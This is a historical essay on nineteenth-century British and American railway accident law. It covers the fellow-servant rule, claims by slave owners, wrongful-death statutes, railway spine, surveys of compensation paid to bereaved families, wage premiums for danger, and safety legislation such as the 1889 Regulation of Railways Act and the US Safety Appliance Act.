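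A trespasser could expect almost no compensation. Companies had a duty not to injure trespassers deliberately or recklessly, but they did not have to run trains with them in mind, and a person on the track was usually negligent as well. Courts in the slave states applied the same rules even when slave owners sued. In the Supreme Court of South Carolina's *Felder v. Louisville, Cincinnati & Charleston Rail Road* (1842), the victim was an enslaved man who had fallen asleep on the rails in long grass. Finkelman lists later cases from Georgia and North Carolina in which owners lost. In one, the dead man was deaf, and the court ruled that the engineer could reasonably assume he would hear the whistle and move.

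Children gained an exception in *Sioux City and Pacific Railroad v Stout* (1873), when the United States Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a small boy whose foot had been crushed while he played on an unlocked turntable. The company should have expected children to play there, and a lock would have cost it very little.

### When the victim died

A railway could owe more for breaking a passenger's leg than for killing him. Under the common law, a claim for bodily injury was personal to the victim, so it ended at death, and relatives had no claim of their own for losing him. The main authority was *Baker v Bolton* (1808), in which a stagecoach overturned, bruising a man and hurting his wife so badly that she died a month later. The judge ruled that in a civil court "the death of a human being cannot be complained of ...", so he allowed the husband damages only for his own bruises and for the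 loss of his wife's company until her death.

American courts had not clearly adopted this rule until Eliza Ann Hewins sued the Berkshire Railroad. According to American Heritage, her husband Joseph was riding back to the station with his work crew on a snowy day in the early 1840s when a switchman sent their car towards the closed door of an engine house. He died within a day, leaving her with three children and no income. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court dismissed her claim in *Carey v. Berkshire Railroad* (1848), which was brought in the name of Lockwood Carey and wife, probably because she had remarried. The judges knew that a father in New York had won damages for the death of his ten-year-old son, but they gave the case little weight because nobody there had questioned his right to sue. They said that any change in the law was up to the legislature, although the same court had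 openly relied on policy when it rejected Farwell's claim six years earlier.

Even if the court had let Hewins sue over a death, the railway could have answered that the switchman was her husband's fellow servant.

Under an 1840 Massachusetts statute, a railway whose negligence killed a passenger could be fined between $500 and $5,000, and the money went to the widow and heirs. The statute did not cover workers. The court in Hewins's case described the money as a gift from the state, since the amount depended on how much the company was to blame and not on what the family had lost. In *Commonwealth v. Eastern Railroad* (1855), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court nonetheless recognised that one of the statute's main purposes was to support widows and children.

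Another Massachusetts statute, passed in 1842, allowed some injury claims to pass to the victim's estate. This helped only if the victim had lived long enough to have a claim, a question the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered in *Hollenbeck v. Berkshire Railroad* (1852). In an 1851 case, a witness testified that the victim might have stirred a little after the witness reached her, but the trial judge treated the death as instantaneous and told the jury that the claim must fail.

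Britain changed the rule by statute in 1846. Until then, when an engine killed someone, a coroner's jury could order the company to forfeit the engine's value, an old penalty known as a deodand. Parliament abolished deodands that year and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which let a dead person's executor sue within twelve months for the benefit of the husband, wife, parents and children. Juries could set the damages according to what each of them had lost. The Act allowed a claim only if the victim could have sued had he lived. It gave passengers' widows a valuable right, but a brakeman's widow faced every defence the company could have used against her husband, and she could rarely win once the English judges adopted common employment in 1850.

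### The hired slave

Southern railways and steamboats hired many enslaved workers from their owners. When an enslaved worker was hurt, the owner sued, and the company often pleaded the fellow-servant rule. Finkelman found that this defense almost always failed. Courts or arbitrators in Virginia, Georgia, Kentucky, South Carolina, Florida and Louisiana refused to apply the rule to enslaved workers.

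The leading case was *Scudder v Woodbridge* (1846) in Georgia. Ned, an enslaved carpenter, drowned when a steamboat's water wheel caught him, and a jury awarded his owner $500. Judge Joseph Henry Lumpkin upheld the award, answering Shaw's reasons in turn. He wrote that free workers could object to a careless colleague, but slaves would be punished at once for doing so, and they could not refuse a dangerous order or leave. He also warned that "the life of no hired slave would be safe" if owners could not sue the people who hired their slaves.

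That warning depends on the idea that employers take more care when they have to pay for injuries. O'Neall had made this argument on behalf of a free fireman in 1841, and lost. Shaw believed that free workers would be safer without the right to sue. Some judges accepted O'Neall's reasoning once the loss fell on a slave owner, and Finkelman concludes that these judges cared more about protecting owners' property than about the humanity they sometimes invoked.

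Two cases involving enslaved workers are especially similar to those of the free workers. In Kentucky, an engineer ran his train too fast while the crew were adding cars to it, and an enslaved man named Henry lost his leg. The railroad cited Farwell's case and lost. In Virginia, a railroad hired a man named Arthur as a fireman and paid his owner extra because the work was dangerous. Twelve days later, an engineer's carelessness caused a collision that killed Arthur. Shaw had presumed that a higher price for dangerous work settled who should bear the loss, and by that reasoning Arthur's owner would have recovered nothing. The arbitrators found for the owner in 1857, partly because they regarded Arthur as hired property.

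Slave owners also had more bargaining power than most free workers. Some hired out enslaved men on condition that they stayed out of mines or away from explosives. In *Duncan v. South Carolina Rail Road* (Court of Appeals of South Carolina, 1846), the contract forbade the company to carry an enslaved man by train except to his place of work. He died jumping from a train he should not have been on, and his owner won the case.

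North Carolina's judges ruled the other way in 1858, in a case that also arose from a neglected switch. They reasoned that an owner could protect himself through the hiring contract, and that it would be strange for him to recover where a free man in the same accident could not. This at least treated the owner and the free worker alike, by denying payment to both. Elsewhere, the owner received the money, and the injured man or his family received none of it. Emancipation ended both the owner's claim and the exception, so a freedman who took Arthur's job was subject to the fellow-servant rule.

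### One collision and four victims

Suppose a switchman in South Carolina in 1860 carelessly sends a passenger train into a line of standing freight cars. Four people each lose a leg: a passenger, the engineer, an enslaved fireman whom the railway has hired, and a man walking along the track.

| Victim | Who can sue | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The passenger | The railway pays | It must answer to passengers for its switchman's carelessness |
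| Engineer | The engineer | The railway pays nothing | The switchman is his fellow servant, as in Murray's case |
| Hired fireman | His owner | The railway pays the owner | The state's judges ruled in 1860 that a slave was not a fellow servant |
| Man on the track | The man himself | The railway pays nothing | He was trespassing, and nobody hurt him deliberately or recklessly |

A switchman's single mistake causes four identical injuries. The railway pays for two of them, and one of those payments goes to someone who was not at the scene.

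If all four had died, the passenger's family would have had no claim at common law, though by 1860 many states had passed statutes like Britain's that allowed one. The fireman's owner could still have sued, because he had lost property. If a separate company had owned the track and employed the switchman, the engineer might have been able to sue it, by Shaw's reasoning.

### Railway spine

The collision in this example clearly hurt people. From the 1860s, courts also had to judge claims from passengers who walked away from a wreck apparently unharmed and fell ill days or weeks later. They complained of back pain, weakness, poor sleep and failing memory, and many said they could no longer work. Doctors and lawyers called the condition railway spine. Surgeons could find no wound, so a jury had to decide whether the passenger was injured at all.

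John Eric Erichsen, a surgeon at University College Hospital in London, gave claimants their best medical argument in *On Railway and Other Injuries of the Nervous System* (1866). He held that a violent jolt could damage the spinal cord without breaking any bone, much as a hammer blow can demagnetize a magnet. He thought the damage could worsen over time, which would explain why the symptoms appeared late. His evidence came mostly from the symptoms of living patients. He had very few post-mortem examinations, so he could not show the damaged cords his theory required.

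Herbert Page argued in *Injuries of the Spine and Spinal Cord without Apparent Mechanical Lesion* (1883) that bone, ligament and muscle protect the cord too well for a jolt to injure it easily, and that the terror of a collision could produce most of the patients' symptoms. He did not think that most patients were frauds, but he observed that many improved once the company had settled, and he suspected that the hope of compensation prolonged their illness. Page was surgeon to the London and North Western Railway, which had a financial interest in the question. Some patients may also have improved after settling because the strain of the lawsuit had ended, or because they would have recovered with time anyway.

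Page had the stronger argument about the spinal cord, but this did not settle what courts should do, because a passenger whose health was ruined by fright in a collision was just as unable to work as one with a damaged spine. Cases without a collision were harder. In *Victorian Railways Commissioners v Coultas* (1888), a gatekeeper in Melbourne let a couple drive onto a level crossing as a train approached. It narrowly missed them, but Mary Coultas fainted, became seriously ill and miscarried. A jury awarded damages. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for the colonies, reversed the award because it considered illness from fright alone too remote a consequence of the gatekeeper's mistake. The judges worried that allowing the claim would encourage imaginary ones. English judges began to allow claims for illness caused by fear for one's own safety in 1901, in a case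 where a horse-drawn van had crashed into a pub and terrified a pregnant woman behind the bar.

Almost all of this dispute concerned passengers. A guard or fireman on the same train could develop the same symptoms, but if a colleague had caused the collision, the doctrine of common employment barred his claim regardless of the medical evidence.

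## Studies of verdicts, settlements and wages: what injured people received

Most people hurt by the railways never got a court judgment. Some settled, some accepted help on the company's terms, and many got nothing. Historians and economists have used published opinions, trial-court registers, company letters and surveys of bereaved families to try to work out what victims received. These sources give very different impressions, and the longest scholarly debate began with the least complete of them, the opinions of appeal judges.

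### Did negligence law subsidise industry?

Morton Horwitz, a Harvard legal historian, argued in *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977) that judges had made ordinary people pay for economic growth. In his account, before the nineteenth century anyone who failed in a legal duty had to pay for the resulting harm, whether or not he had been careless. Judges then began to require proof of carelessness, which Horwitz says they did partly "to provide substantial subsidies for those who undertook schemes of economic development" (quoted in Kaczorowski, *The Common-Law Background of Nineteenth-Century Tort Law*, 1990). Wahl's *Twice-Told Tales* (2002) lists the people Horwitz thought had paid for this, including farmers, workers and consumers.

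Open Casebook's *Notes* discuss *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), one of the main cases in the debate. A man trying to part his dog from another in a fight raised his stick and hit the other dog's owner in the eye. Chief Justice Shaw, who had ruled against the engine driver Farwell eight years earlier, held that the victim had to show that the man had not used ordinary care.

Suppose that sparks from a railway's engines burn $10,000 worth of hay a year, and that $8,000 worth would have burned even if the crews had been careful. Under strict liability the railway pays $10,000. Under a negligence rule it pays $2,000, and the farmers bear the other $8,000. If the farmers could once have recovered all $10,000, the judges who adopted the negligence rule gave the railway a new subsidy of $8,000 a year at the farmers' expense. If the law had never made anyone pay for accidents that care could not prevent,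 there was no new subsidy, because the farmers had never been entitled to that money.

Kaczorowski thinks courts looked for fault long before railways. In an English case of 1374, a surgeon made a patient's wounded hand worse. The chief justice compared him to a farrier, who should be liable for a horse he harmed through negligence, but not for one he failed to cure after doing all he could. Kaczorowski also finds strict liability, especially for carriers who lost goods, and doubts anyone will ever establish which standard came first. He concludes that liability based on fault was in place by the eighteenth century, too early for judges to have invented it for industry.

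*The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (Rabin 2002) describes how Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, tested Horwitz's claim. For a 1981 article, he read every nineteenth-century opinion on accidental injury and similar wrongs from the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California. For another in 1989, he read the opinions from South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860. He also reread the cases Horwitz had cited. He found little sign of an earlier strict rule, and he found that judges applied the negligence rule firmly against railways. They were reluctant to rule that a victim had been careless instead of leaving the question to the jury, and they held companies that carried passengers to an especially high standard. Schwartz concluded that the courts had generally made industry pay for the harm its carelessness caused.

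He admitted one large exception, injured workers. In 1989 he suggested that judges pitied sailors as poor men and identified with railway passengers, but felt little for railwaymen, who were too well paid to pity and too far below a judge socially to identify with. Rabin finds this strained. A railwayman hit by a train while walking through town on his day off would have had the same claim as any other pedestrian, so the judges' feelings about railwaymen can't explain why he lost when he was hurt at work. Rabin thinks judges saw an injury at work as a matter of contract, with the danger included in the bargain. That fits Shaw's reasoning in Farwell's case and explains why factory hands and miners lost to the same defences.

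The exception for workers matters more for railways than for accident law in general. Russell (1991), in *Historical Study of Personal Injury Litigation*, points out that 64 per cent of the workers killed on the job in Massachusetts in the 1850s and 1860s worked for railways. He argues that a theory of nineteenth-century accident law should start from these workers. He also objects to Schwartz's choice of South Carolina, where most people were enslaved and there was little industry. Fourteen of the state's eighteen personal injury appeals before 1860 concerned enslaved people, and Schwartz treated these separately too.

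Peter Karsten defended the judges again in *Heart Versus Head* (1997), another study of judge-made law. Open Casebook reports that he concluded injured people who sued for negligence faced no new "roadblocks and hurdles". Russell had used the same phrase six years earlier for obstacles that "only lucky and persistent litigants could surmount". Both may be right, because Karsten studied the legal rules and Russell studied the process of going to court.

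Horwitz's critics have the stronger argument about change. Open Casebook gives most credit to the objection that hardly anyone sued over a personal injury before the middle of the century. If so, there was no age of generous awards for *Brown v. Kendall* to end. Horwitz does not also need to show, as the economist Wahl argues he must, that judges agreed among themselves to favour business. A rule can shift costs from a company to its workers whatever the judges intended, and Shaw's stated reasons in Farwell's case concerned safety and wages, not growth.

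The legal scholar Richard Epstein has doubted that accident law could move wealth to industry, since a company may be the victim in one case and the defendant in the next. Open Casebook answers that some people are not worth suing. A railway could injure thousands of trainmen in a decade, but if a switchman wrecked a train, the company could not recover the cost of the locomotive from his wages. There is little left to dispute about injured railway workers. Even Schwartz accepted that the law treated them harshly.

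### What appeal cases leave out

Published opinions are good evidence of the rules that lawyers had in mind when they bargained, but they do not show how many victims sued, how often they won, or what the rest accepted. Reading them only for doctrine can also mislead. Schwartz cited *State v. Tupper*, an early South Carolina case about locomotive sparks, as a sign that judges held railways to a strict standard. Russell reread the opinion and found that the railway lost because its charter barred steam engines from that stretch of line.

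Russell also collected counts from trial courts, where lawsuits begin. Tort suits, which include injury claims, were five of the 291 civil suits in Chippewa County, Wisconsin, between 1854 and 1864. A study of St Louis found 57 tort suits among 1,016 suits from 1820 to 1865. In one South Carolina district, every judgment in the spring of 1845 concerned debt. The South Carolina Canal and Rail Road Company, whose first locomotive blew up within six months, faced only three personal injury suits in Charleston's main civil court in about seven years. In one of them, a passenger sought $5,000 after an axle broke and his car overturned. The jury found for the railroad, and the passenger eventually had to pay it $29 in costs.

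Suits became more common later. In New York County, torts rose from 0.6 per cent of judgments in 1870 to 11.8 per cent in 1910. The historian Randolph Bergstrom concluded that population, accident numbers, lawyers' fees and changes in the law did not explain the rise. He attributes it to New Yorkers becoming less willing to bear the cost of an injury themselves.

More lawsuits did not necessarily bring injured people much more money. Wash Park Prophet (2023) reprints the abstract of a study of suits against California streetcar companies in the early twentieth century. Few cases reached trial, plaintiffs lost about half, and those who won received very little. The study concludes that Schwartz was wrong to call accident law generous. Streetcars were not main-line railways, but many of the people they hurt were passengers and pedestrians, who did not face the fellow-servant rule.

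### What families received around 1900

Because most claims never reached a court, the best evidence comes from surveys that tried to trace every fatal accident in a place. Several American states ran such surveys while deciding whether to replace negligence law. The economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor brought them together in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (2000). The table gives seven of their eight samples and the average for all eight. The average payments count families who got nothing as zero.

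| Families of men killed at work | Families | Received nothing | Average payment, in years of the man's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erie County, New York, 1907–08 | 60 | 35% | 0.69 |
| Manhattan, before 1910 | 48 | 38% | 0.78 |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 1906–07 | 165 | 26% | 0.47 |
| Illinois, before 1911 | 274 | 61% | 0.58 |
| Minnesota, 1909–10 | 45 | 22% | 1.12 |
| Pennsylvania, 1914 | 128 | 53% | 0.34 |
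| A Virginia coal company, 1916–18 | 44 | 29% | 0.41 |
| All eight samples | 875 | 45% | 0.56 |

A little more than half of the bereaved families received something, and the average family received about half a year's pay. Fishback and Kantor valued the dead man's lost earnings at ten to twenty years' pay, so employers replaced roughly 3 to 6 per cent of that loss.

Payments also varied widely around the average. In the Pennsylvania sample of 1914, four families in five received less than half a year's pay, while one received more than four years' pay. For two-thirds of these families, expenses from the accident exceeded what the employer gave them. Fishback and Kantor compare the system to a lottery in which most people got nothing or enough for a funeral.

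Negligence law could partly explain this pattern, even if courts applied it fairly. Surveys of accident causes attributed between 0.2 and 48 per cent of accidents to the employer, so a court applying the rules strictly would have awarded many of these families nothing. By that standard, the share who went unpaid looks low. But families with good claims should then have received close to their full loss, and in three of the four samples that Fishback and Kantor examine in detail, fewer than one family in a hundred received more than four years' pay. Either almost no employers were at fault, or those at fault usually settled for much less than the full loss.

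Employers could settle cheaply because families needed money at once and a final judgment could take four years. In Minnesota, families and employers settled 89 per cent of fatal cases without going to court. A federal researcher who interviewed widows in Pennsylvania found that many had thought a claim pointless because the witnesses worked for the same employer and feared for their jobs. Hiring a lawyer seems to have helped. In Minnesota, each extra dollar a family spent on legal expenses was associated with about three dollars more in compensation, though lawyers probably took the stronger cases.

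The law still had some influence on what employers paid. At the Virginia coal company in the table, lawyers gave an opinion on each accident. The company paid all 52 injured survivors in cases where the lawyers thought it might be liable, but only some of those in cases where they thought it was not. But in Michigan between 1897 and 1903, about a third of workers off work for five days or fewer received some of their wages, a similar share to those off for months. Nobody would have sued over a few lost days, so some employers were evidently paying to keep good workers.

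Fishback and Kantor's figures leave out railway workers engaged in interstate traffic, because federal laws of 1906 and 1908 gave them a separate right to sue. Before those laws, railwaymen faced the same defences as miners and factory hands, so the surveys are a reasonable but indirect guide to what a trainman's widow might expect to receive.

Some direct evidence survives for one railway, the Illinois Central. *Courting Risk* (Williams-Searle, 1999) uses its archives to follow injured trainmen and their families in Iowa. The railway settled nine cases there between 1890 and 1893, and in half of them the claimants received less than 6 per cent of what they asked for. Peter Roy sued for $12,000 over the death of brakeman Albinus Roy and accepted $500. Mary Stewart, whose husband died coupling cars, sued for $15,000 and accepted $800. Nelly Lumley asked for $4,980 and received $305.

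Wages are a better measure of people's loss than the sums they claimed, because a lawyer could ask for any amount. For a man earning $40 to $50 a month, these three settlements come to between six and twenty months' pay. In Fishback and Kantor's detailed samples, families who received any payment got an average of eight to nineteen months' pay. The railway therefore paid about as much as other employers did, at least to families who sued, but the number who never sued is unknown.

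Injured men who could hold out sometimes did better. F. H. Knott, a fireman who fell into a coal tender, won $9,000 from a jury and persisted through a three-year appeal. Edward Laughlin, a brakeman, was crushed between cars at Ackley, Iowa, in 1868. The Illinois Central paid his wages for six months and then stopped. His medicine alone had cost $400. He sued, but died of his injuries before the case ended. A jury awarded his estate $10,000, but the Iowa Supreme Court reversed the verdict because the jurors had been too ready to overlook his own supposed carelessness. Iowa had removed the fellow-servant rule for railways in 1862, but the company could still use a worker's own carelessness as a defence.

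### Relief funds, jobs for the maimed and union insurance

Companies had helped some injured men without a lawsuit since the first decades of the railways. Managers decided case by case and insisted that the money was a gift, not an admission of fault. In 1885 the conductor F. Clark missed eight weeks of work because of frostbite. He lost $145.35 in wages, and the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy gave him $75. In return for help, a man usually had to sign away his right to sue. E. B. Jessup, whose foot was amputated after a coupling accident, could not read and signed such a paper believing it was a receipt. The Chicago and North Western had promised him work as a fireman, but when he arrived to start, there was no job.

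In the 1880s several railways replaced these personal decisions with relief departments, which paid members fixed benefits regardless of fault. The Baltimore and Ohio set one up in 1880, the Pennsylvania in 1886 and the Burlington in 1889. These benefits were quicker and surer than a lawsuit, but the men paid most of the contributions. Membership was officially voluntary, though men who refused to join could lose their jobs, and anyone who left or lost his job forfeited his contributions. A member who claimed benefits also had to give up his right to sue, so workers largely funded the railway's release from liability.

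Company surgeons decided which injured workers qualified for help from the company. The Burlington railroad told its surgeons to question an injured man as soon as he arrived, before he could talk to "sympathizing or designing friends". It would not pay for treatment by an outside doctor, so a worker who later went to court might have no medical witness of his own.

For many maimed men, the most valuable help was another job. Railways employed them as watchmen and flagmen, and the Pennsylvania Railroad put a man who had lost a leg in charge of its library in New York. By the end of the 1880s, Williams-Searle writes, most companies had stopped hiring trainmen with even slight disabilities. Managers expected them to work slowly and get hurt again, worried that the sight of them made passengers nervous, and suspected that they would seek compensation for old injuries. Nelson Baldwin, a brakeman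 whose arm was crushed after three days on the job, tried making cigars but could not keep up, and became a waiter.

Trainmen also insured each other, partly because commercial insurers often refused them. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, a union that began as a fraternal society, started an insurance fund in 1867. The fund paid members who lost a hand, a foot or their sight, and the families of members who died. The conductors started theirs in 1882 and the brakemen in 1884. These funds covered only part of the workforce, because many trainmen did not belong to a brotherhood and the engineers' union excluded Black men.

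Members of the railway brotherhoods could be hard on comrades who had not bought insurance. Many thought that a competent man did not get hurt, and during a long debate over a home for disabled engineers, one member complained that it would keep the shiftless in luxury. The engineers abandoned that plan in 1900. A home at Highland Park, Illinois, which all the brotherhoods eventually supported, had five residents in early 1893 and twenty in 1900, when American railways were injuring tens of thousands of workers a year.

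### Did wages pay for the danger in advance?

Relief funds and union insurance left most of the cost with the men, unless the railways were already covering it through higher pay. Shaw had presumed in Farwell's case that they were. Fishback and Kantor give the formula that economists use to test this:

Δw = Δp × V

Here Δw is the extra yearly wage for the more dangerous job, Δp is the extra chance of the accident in a year, and V is the monetary value of the loss. The formula gives the premium that would fully cover the added risk.

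1. A yard labourer has a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year, and a brakeman has an 8 in 1,000 chance. The added risk, Δp, is 6 in 1,000, or 0.006.
2. The brakeman's death would cost his family $9,000, or fifteen years' pay at $600 a year. This is V.
3. The premium, Δw, is 0.006 × $9,000 = $54 a year, or 9 per cent of his pay.

A railway with a thousand brakemen would then pay them $54,000 a year for the danger, and on average six more of them would die each year than among a thousand labourers. Six deaths at $9,000 each also come to $54,000, so the railway would have paid the full cost. But the widow of a man who died after three years would have only what was left of his $162 in extra pay. To protect her, he would have had to spend all the extra pay on life insurance, which trainmen had trouble buying.

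The premium would also give the company a reason to make the work safer. If new equipment halved the added risk, the railway could in time save $27,000 a year in wages. If wages covered only 38 per cent of the loss, the railway would save about $10,000 and might not buy equipment that was well worth its cost.

All this assumes that men knew the danger and could easily find other work. The trainmen Williams-Searle studied knew the job was dangerous, but many believed that skill and nerve would protect them, and men who believe that will accept a smaller premium. Wages also could not compensate people who did not work for the railways, who made up most of the American dead.

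Fishback and Kantor tested the theory across industries in *Square Deal or Raw Deal?* (1992), using surveys of individual workers in several states between 1884 and 1903. They asked whether men in more dangerous industries earned more, and how much of the added expected loss the extra pay covered. It covered 38 per cent in Maine, 63 per cent in Kansas and 220 per cent in California. They found no premium for women in Indianapolis or children in New Jersey, perhaps because their risks were lower and varied less.

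Men do seem to have earned a premium for dangerous work, but the estimates vary too much to say that it was adequate. If they were all right, the brakeman's $54 would have been about $21 in Maine and $119 in California. Comparing industries also makes it hard to separate danger from other things that raise pay, such as dirt, isolation or a shortage of workers. California's employers may have paid well for reasons that had little to do with accidents.

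Railways allow a closer comparison because one industry employed men in jobs with very different levels of danger. Kim and Fishback (1993), in *Institutional Change, Compensating Differentials, and Accident Risk in American Railroading, 1892–1945*, related wages to accident risk in railway occupations. For 1892 to 1909, they found higher wages in jobs with more deaths and in jobs with more injuries. From these wage differences, they estimated the labour market value of a railwayman's life at $30,000 to $36,000 in 1967 dollars. This was very roughly $8,000 to $9,000 in 1900 dollars, or about a man's lifetime earnings. The corresponding value for a non-fatal injury was slightly more than a year's income.

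This is the strongest evidence for Shaw's premise, but it comes from half a century after Farwell's accident, when unions were stronger and the ICC had begun to publish the risks. It is also an average, and a year's income was generous for a sprained wrist but far too little for Baldwin's crushed arm. The calculation for injuries also depends on the companies' patchy reports.

Kim and Fishback found that, over the whole period to 1945, the premiums shrank as unions spread and the federal government took a larger part in setting wages. A union that negotiates one pay scale for many jobs can narrow the pay gap between safe and dangerous ones. But federal laws were also making railways more liable for accidents, and workers who can expect compensation for an injury have less need of extra pay beforehand. These changes happened together, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

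British evidence points the other way on unions. Anderson followed 838 men in the traffic departments of the Great Central, the Great Western and the London and South Western railways from 1902 to 1912. Following the same men let him control for lasting differences, such as strength or ambition, that might affect how dangerous a job each man took. He also controlled for changes in workers' compensation law. He found that wages included a premium for the risk of death, which grew as more railwaymen joined unions. He found no premium for the risk of injury, but a new official definition of an injury at the end of 1906 had made that risk hard to measure.

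The Amalgamated Society of Railway Servants, the largest railway union, had good reasons to bargain over danger. About 59 per cent of its members in 1911 worked in five grades that the Board of Trade considered dangerous, and J. E. Williams, its leader from 1910, had lost a leg in a railway accident. The wage premium for danger was highest in 1911 and 1912. In those years there was also a national strike, and the government promised that companies could raise their charges to cover higher wages, so the union may not have been the only cause. If the companies did raise their charges, passengers and shippers paid part of the premium.

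The British and American results can both be right. Anderson's period ends before the First World War, when the American government began to set railway wages directly, and a union still fighting for recognition may behave differently from one that administers a national pay scale. His sample also probably makes the companies look better than they were, because it includes only men who stayed employed throughout. It leaves out any guard or shunter who was killed, or who lost a leg and had to leave, before 1912.

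## Statutes: how long safety regulation took, and why

Courts left most injured railway workers without compensation, and it is uncertain how much of their risk their wages covered. Legislatures could make companies pay for more injuries or fit safer equipment. For equipment, the delay can be measured as the regulatory lag, the number of years between a hazard having a known, workable remedy and the law requiring that remedy.

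### Britain: inspectors who could not give orders

Parliament began regulating railway safety within ten years of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opening, but it did little for railway workers until the 1890s. *First Principles of Railway Signalling*, an early twentieth-century handbook, sets out most of the safety Acts.

| Year | Act | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Railway Regulation Act | Created railway inspectors and accident returns |
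| 1842 | Railway Regulation Act | Let the Board of Trade delay the opening of an unsafe new line |
| 1868 | Regulation of Railways Act | Gave passengers on long non-stop runs a way to alert the crew |
| 1871 | Regulation of Railways Act | Made companies report accidents to anyone, including workers |
| 1880 | Employers' Liability Act | Let workers sue over some colleagues' carelessness |
| 1889 | Regulation of Railways Act | Let the Board order safer signalling and automatic brakes for passenger traffic |
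| 1893 | Railway Regulation Act | Let the Board act against excessive working hours |
| 1897 | Workmen's Compensation Act | Gave injured workers fixed payments without proof of fault |
| 1900 | Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act | Let the Board make rules for dangerous railway work |

vLex's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* gives the text of the first of these. A company had to give a month's notice before opening a line and, if the Board asked, report accidents that injured anyone. Inspectors could enter and examine any railway. To keep them independent, the Act excluded anyone who had been a director or officer of a railway company in the previous year.

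The early returns concentrated on the public. In February 1842 the officers of the Board's Railway Department reported that 24 people had died the year before in accidents that passengers could not have prevented. They also listed 28 company servants who had died in accidents that did not endanger the public, but noted that this figure was incomplete because the Board had not asked companies for it. They reported that collisions in which one train ran into another ahead of it had fallen from 17 in the eight months to April 1841 to five in the next nine. They attributed much of the fall to fixed signals, better lamps and proper timetables, which companies had adopted on the inspectors' advice.

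Once a line was open, inspectors could investigate an accident and publish their findings, but the company did not have to follow their recommendations. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book) expressly denied them "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". It also required companies to report any accident that hurt "any person whomsoever", with a fine of up to £20 for failing to do so.

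Inspectors had much more power over new lines. They could refuse to pass a new branch line until it had the best signals then in general use, but an old main line with far more trains could keep running without them, even after their absence had caused an accident. Parliament responded by requiring companies to report, from 1873, how much of their track had modern signalling and, from 1878, how many of their passenger trains had continuous brakes, which the driver can apply along the whole train.

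### Armagh

On 12 June 1889, a Sunday school excursion left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, with 15 vehicles, two more than the driver had expected. He told the stationmaster that the train was too heavy for his engine, then changed his mind and set off. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002) reprints the official report on the accident. The train stalled near the top of a long incline, and the company's chief clerk, who was riding on the engine, decided to take it on in two parts. The crew put stones under the wheels of the rear vehicles and uncoupled them. When the front part eased back slightly, the rear ten vehicles rolled about a mile and a half down the hill and hit the next passenger train. The inspector counted 78 dead, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and 260 injured. ORR, the present British rail regulator, puts the deaths at 80.

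The excursion train had a continuous brake, but not an automatic one. It worked only while a pipe connected the carriages to the engine, so uncoupling the train released the brake on the rear part. An automatic brake comes on when the pipe is broken. The inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, blamed the chief clerk for the immediate mistakes, but concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the disaster.

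He also recommended the block system, which divides a line into sections and keeps a second train out of a section until the first has left. The Board already required this on new lines, but the Armagh line had opened in 1864, before the rule. The responsible minister confirmed (Hansard, 15 July 1889) that the line's owner, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, used block working on 23 of its 518 miles and had no engine or carriage with an approved brake. He added that the Board had no power to make the company put a brake van at the rear of its trains.

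Parliament passed a new law within three months of the collision. Under the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, the Board could order companies to adopt the block system on passenger lines, to interlock points and signals so that a signalman could not set them in conflict, and to fit automatic continuous brakes to passenger trains. The Board then gave each company a deadline for complying. Goods trains did not need the brakes.

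### Injured workers and the coupler Britain did not adopt

The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 weakened the doctrine of common employment. A railwayman could now sue his employer over the carelessness of a colleague in charge of a train, an engine, signals or points. He could recover no more than three years' earnings, and the courts soon allowed employers to have workers sign away the right to sue. A government bill to ban such agreements failed in 1894 after the House of Lords insisted on keeping them.

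The Act of 1897 ended the argument over fault for most railway injuries. An injured man received up to half his wages, capped at £1 a week, and the family of a man who died received up to £300. Munsell traces the Act to resentment of the court decision against Charles Priestley, a resentment the Trades Union Congress turned into a political campaign. That campaign runs through the bills of the 1870s and 1890s, but the unions had mainly wanted the right to sue. Fixed payments were the policy of the Unionist politician Joseph Chamberlain.

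Laws to prevent harm took longer. *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006) finds no British law specifically about the safety of railway employees between 1825 and 1893. Even the 1893 Act on working hours, which union-friendly MPs promoted, had the stated purpose of protecting passengers.

In 1899 the President of the Board of Trade, Charles Ritchie, introduced a bill that would have required automatic couplings on all railway vehicles within five years. Critics objected that it imposed a heavy duty when nobody was sure how to carry it out, and Ritchie agreed to wait for a Royal Commission. One of its members explained the Commission's findings to the House of Lords (Hansard, 28 June 1900). Of the 9,244 shunters at work in 1898, 47 died, about four times the death rate in coal mines. The Commission, which included railway managers and directors, agreed unanimously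 that the number of deaths was unnecessarily high. But it had examined 187 patents for automatic couplings and found none that suited British railways. Some could couple wagons but not uncouple them, so a man still had to go between the wagons or reach in with a pole.

The *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act 1900* therefore did not require any coupler. It let the Board make rules on twelve subjects, but the Board had to consider whether a rule would seriously interfere with trade, and companies could appeal. Within about a year, a Member of Parliament complained in Hansard's *Accidents to railway servants* that the Board was applying the Act too weakly. The first rules came in 1902. By the time of the signalling handbook, the Board had made no rules on two of the subjects and had lost an appeal on another.

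### The United States: from state commissions to Congress

American railways developed under state law, and the first regulators were state commissions. Massachusetts set up a commission in 1869 that could investigate and advise but not give orders about equipment. Congress did not legislate on railway equipment until 1893.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1869 | Massachusetts creates its railroad commission |
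| 1871 | A collision at Revere, Massachusetts, kills 29 people |
| 1884 | Massachusetts requires safety couplers on new and repaired freight cars |
| 1887 | Congress creates the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) |
| 1889 | The ICC collects national figures on deaths and injuries |
| 1893 | Congress passes the Safety Appliance Act |
| 1900 | The Act's main requirements take effect after an extension |
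| 1907 | Congress limits train crews to 16 consecutive hours of work |
| 1908 | The Federal Employers' Liability Act takes its lasting form |
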